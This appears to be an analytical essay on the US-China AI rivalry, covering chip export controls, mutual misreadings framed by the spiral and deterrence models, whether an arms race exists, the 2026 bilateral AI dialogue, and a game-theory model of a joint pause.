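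After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, the United States tried to sell technology to Chinese civilians while keeping it from the army. In 2020 it still let almost 98 percent of controlled exports with both civilian and military uses go to China without a license. But it was also adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. By Kot's count, the number listed for supporting the Chinese military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. In October 2022 the government began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone in China, instead of relying on such lists.

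American suspicion had some basis. A study that Kot cites found that private companies made up about 61 percent of the Chinese army's known AI suppliers in 2020. But according to official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5 percent of relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. An official who mistakes the first figure for the share of private companies that supply the army will suspect far too many firms. The United States has mislabeled some firms, or at least failed to defend its labels. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi from a separate list of military companies after Xiaomi sued, though some analysts think the Pentagon did so to protect secret evidence.

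Chinese planners had also studied how the American defense industry works with private companies. So Beijing was partly copying an American practice when it adopted a policy that Americans then treated as a sign of hostile intent.

Kot acknowledges the objection that hostility could explain both the restrictions and the belief that Chinese companies serve the army. American policy in the 1980s supports this objection. Washington wanted an ally against the Soviet Union, so it sold China torpedoes, radar and equipment for making artillery shells, intending to help the Chinese army. Americans became alarmed by links between Chinese companies and the army only once they saw China as a possible enemy.

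### Were the readings wrong?

| Date | Move | Stated purpose | The other side's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | American "Third Offset" strategy | Offset the growing strength of Russia and China | A plan to widen the gap with China |
| July 2017 | China's AI plan | Lead the world in AI by 2030 | A state master plan that puts companies at the army's service |
| October 2022 | American chip controls | Slow China's military modernization | An attempt to preserve American technological dominance |
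| September 2026 | American warning about the copying of AI models | Protect American technology | An attempt to monopolize AI |

Each reading exaggerates something true. The Third Offset strategy was meant to widen a gap. Three weeks before the chip controls came out, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, though Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Washington was "not seeking a decoupling from China." A Chinese official therefore had some grounds for concluding that Washington wanted to hold China back.

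China's drive to make its own chips is the clearest test of whether American pressure changed Chinese behavior. The drive began years before the American export controls, but the controls probably made it more effective. Chinese companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them a reason to buy from the domestic suppliers that Beijing was already trying to build up. Those suppliers' growing share of the Chinese market fits this explanation.

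In 2025 American statements about AI didn't match American policy. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race" in July, but it had withdrawn one set of worldwide chip rules in May, and in December it agreed to H200 chip sales to China. Three days after the plan came out, Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai, without naming the United States, that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

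The H200 decision doesn't fit either of Jervis's models neatly. Under the deterrence model, China would have accepted the concession and demanded more, while under the spiral model it might have felt reassured. Instead it ordered few of the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained this in November 2026 by saying that China was trying to build its own and was "probably many years behind," according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a spiral he should have found the Chinese effort threatening, but he seemed to find it weak. The sale was also a poor signal of goodwill, because a hostile United States might have made it too, to earn money or keep China dependent on American suppliers.

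### Is there an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by as much as 25 percent, compared with a normal 4 or 5 percent. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

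This shows that military AI was a small item, but Wallace's test concerns growth. If the $5 billion had grown by 25 percent a year, it would have reached about $19 billion by 2026, still only around 2 percent of a trillion-dollar budget. A small share therefore doesn't rule out an arms race. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, which would mean growth of about 18 percent a year from the 2020 figure, well within Wallace's range. But the two figures cover different things, since the later one includes the drones themselves. The comparison also covers only one country, while an arms race involves at least two. Most AI spending is still private and has little to do with weapons.

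Scharre thought the security dilemma was real even without an arms race. Even without spending much, armed forces might hand more decisions to machines for fear of being slower than an enemy that had done so, or skip tests to get new systems into service first.

Another reason to doubt that the rivalry is a spiral is that each state may want to be ahead, which they can't both achieve, rather than only to be safe, which they could. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them." China used such a chokepoint in 2025, when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. If each government sees the other's leverage accurately and wants to escape it, better information won't end the competition. It could still prevent some of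 the worst mistakes, such as taking a commercial project for a military one.

The events since 2014 show each side reacting to the other. They are weaker evidence that the conflict rests on a misunderstanding, because each government had ambitions that would have worried the other even if correctly understood.

### Talking while competing

U.S.-China relations improved in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that a spiral need not keep getting worse. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that Trump was "remarkably warm" to Xi at their September summit in Washington, a year after escalating a trade war with China. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear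 which incidents would count. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the same day, calls it "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That addresses Scharre's worry about speed, but a state could make this promise without meaning to keep it, because outsiders can't easily check whether a person approved an attack. Bessent also at one point limited the promise to "major" operations. In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

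### Slowing down, on whose terms?

Fear of China also shaped that autumn's American debate about slowing AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown and warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world, and that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

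From an American point of view, the two requests fit together. If the United States is seven months ahead and pauses alone for three, it keeps a lead of about four months. Controls that slow China down would reduce the lead lost during the pause. From Beijing's point of view, the plan required China to cooperate in staying behind. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook." Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

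President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown for a different reason, saying the United States was already ahead. He and Amodei disagreed about the pace, but both assumed that China must not lead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to ask when two countries would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. In one of their cases, called "Trust," both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each fears pausing alone. A simplified version gives a country 3 points if both pause, 2 if it races while the rival pauses, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. If q is the chance that the rival will pause, pausing is better when

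3q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

so q must be above 50 percent. In this case an exaggerated fear of the rival can cause a race that neither side wants. In their "Preemption" case, racing pays whatever the rival does. If racing against a rival that has paused were worth 4 points instead of 2, racing would always come out ahead and trust would make no difference.

Which case applies depends largely on how much a country fears losing control of AI compared with losing to its rival. The model also suggests that chip controls could have mixed effects, because a country with a large lead can pause more safely, but the country behind may see the pause as its chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues admit there seems to be little room for a joint pause now, though they think concern about losing control is growing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence,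 and their model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

Critics of a pause say that China would carry on. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Alibaba's announced plans for superintelligence and argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." That is a fair objection to the United States pausing alone, but one company's plans don't show what Beijing would do if Washington offered a mutual pause. Beijing's response to Amodei doesn't show this either, because China would have rejected a plan designed to keep it behind whether it was acting out of fear or ambition.
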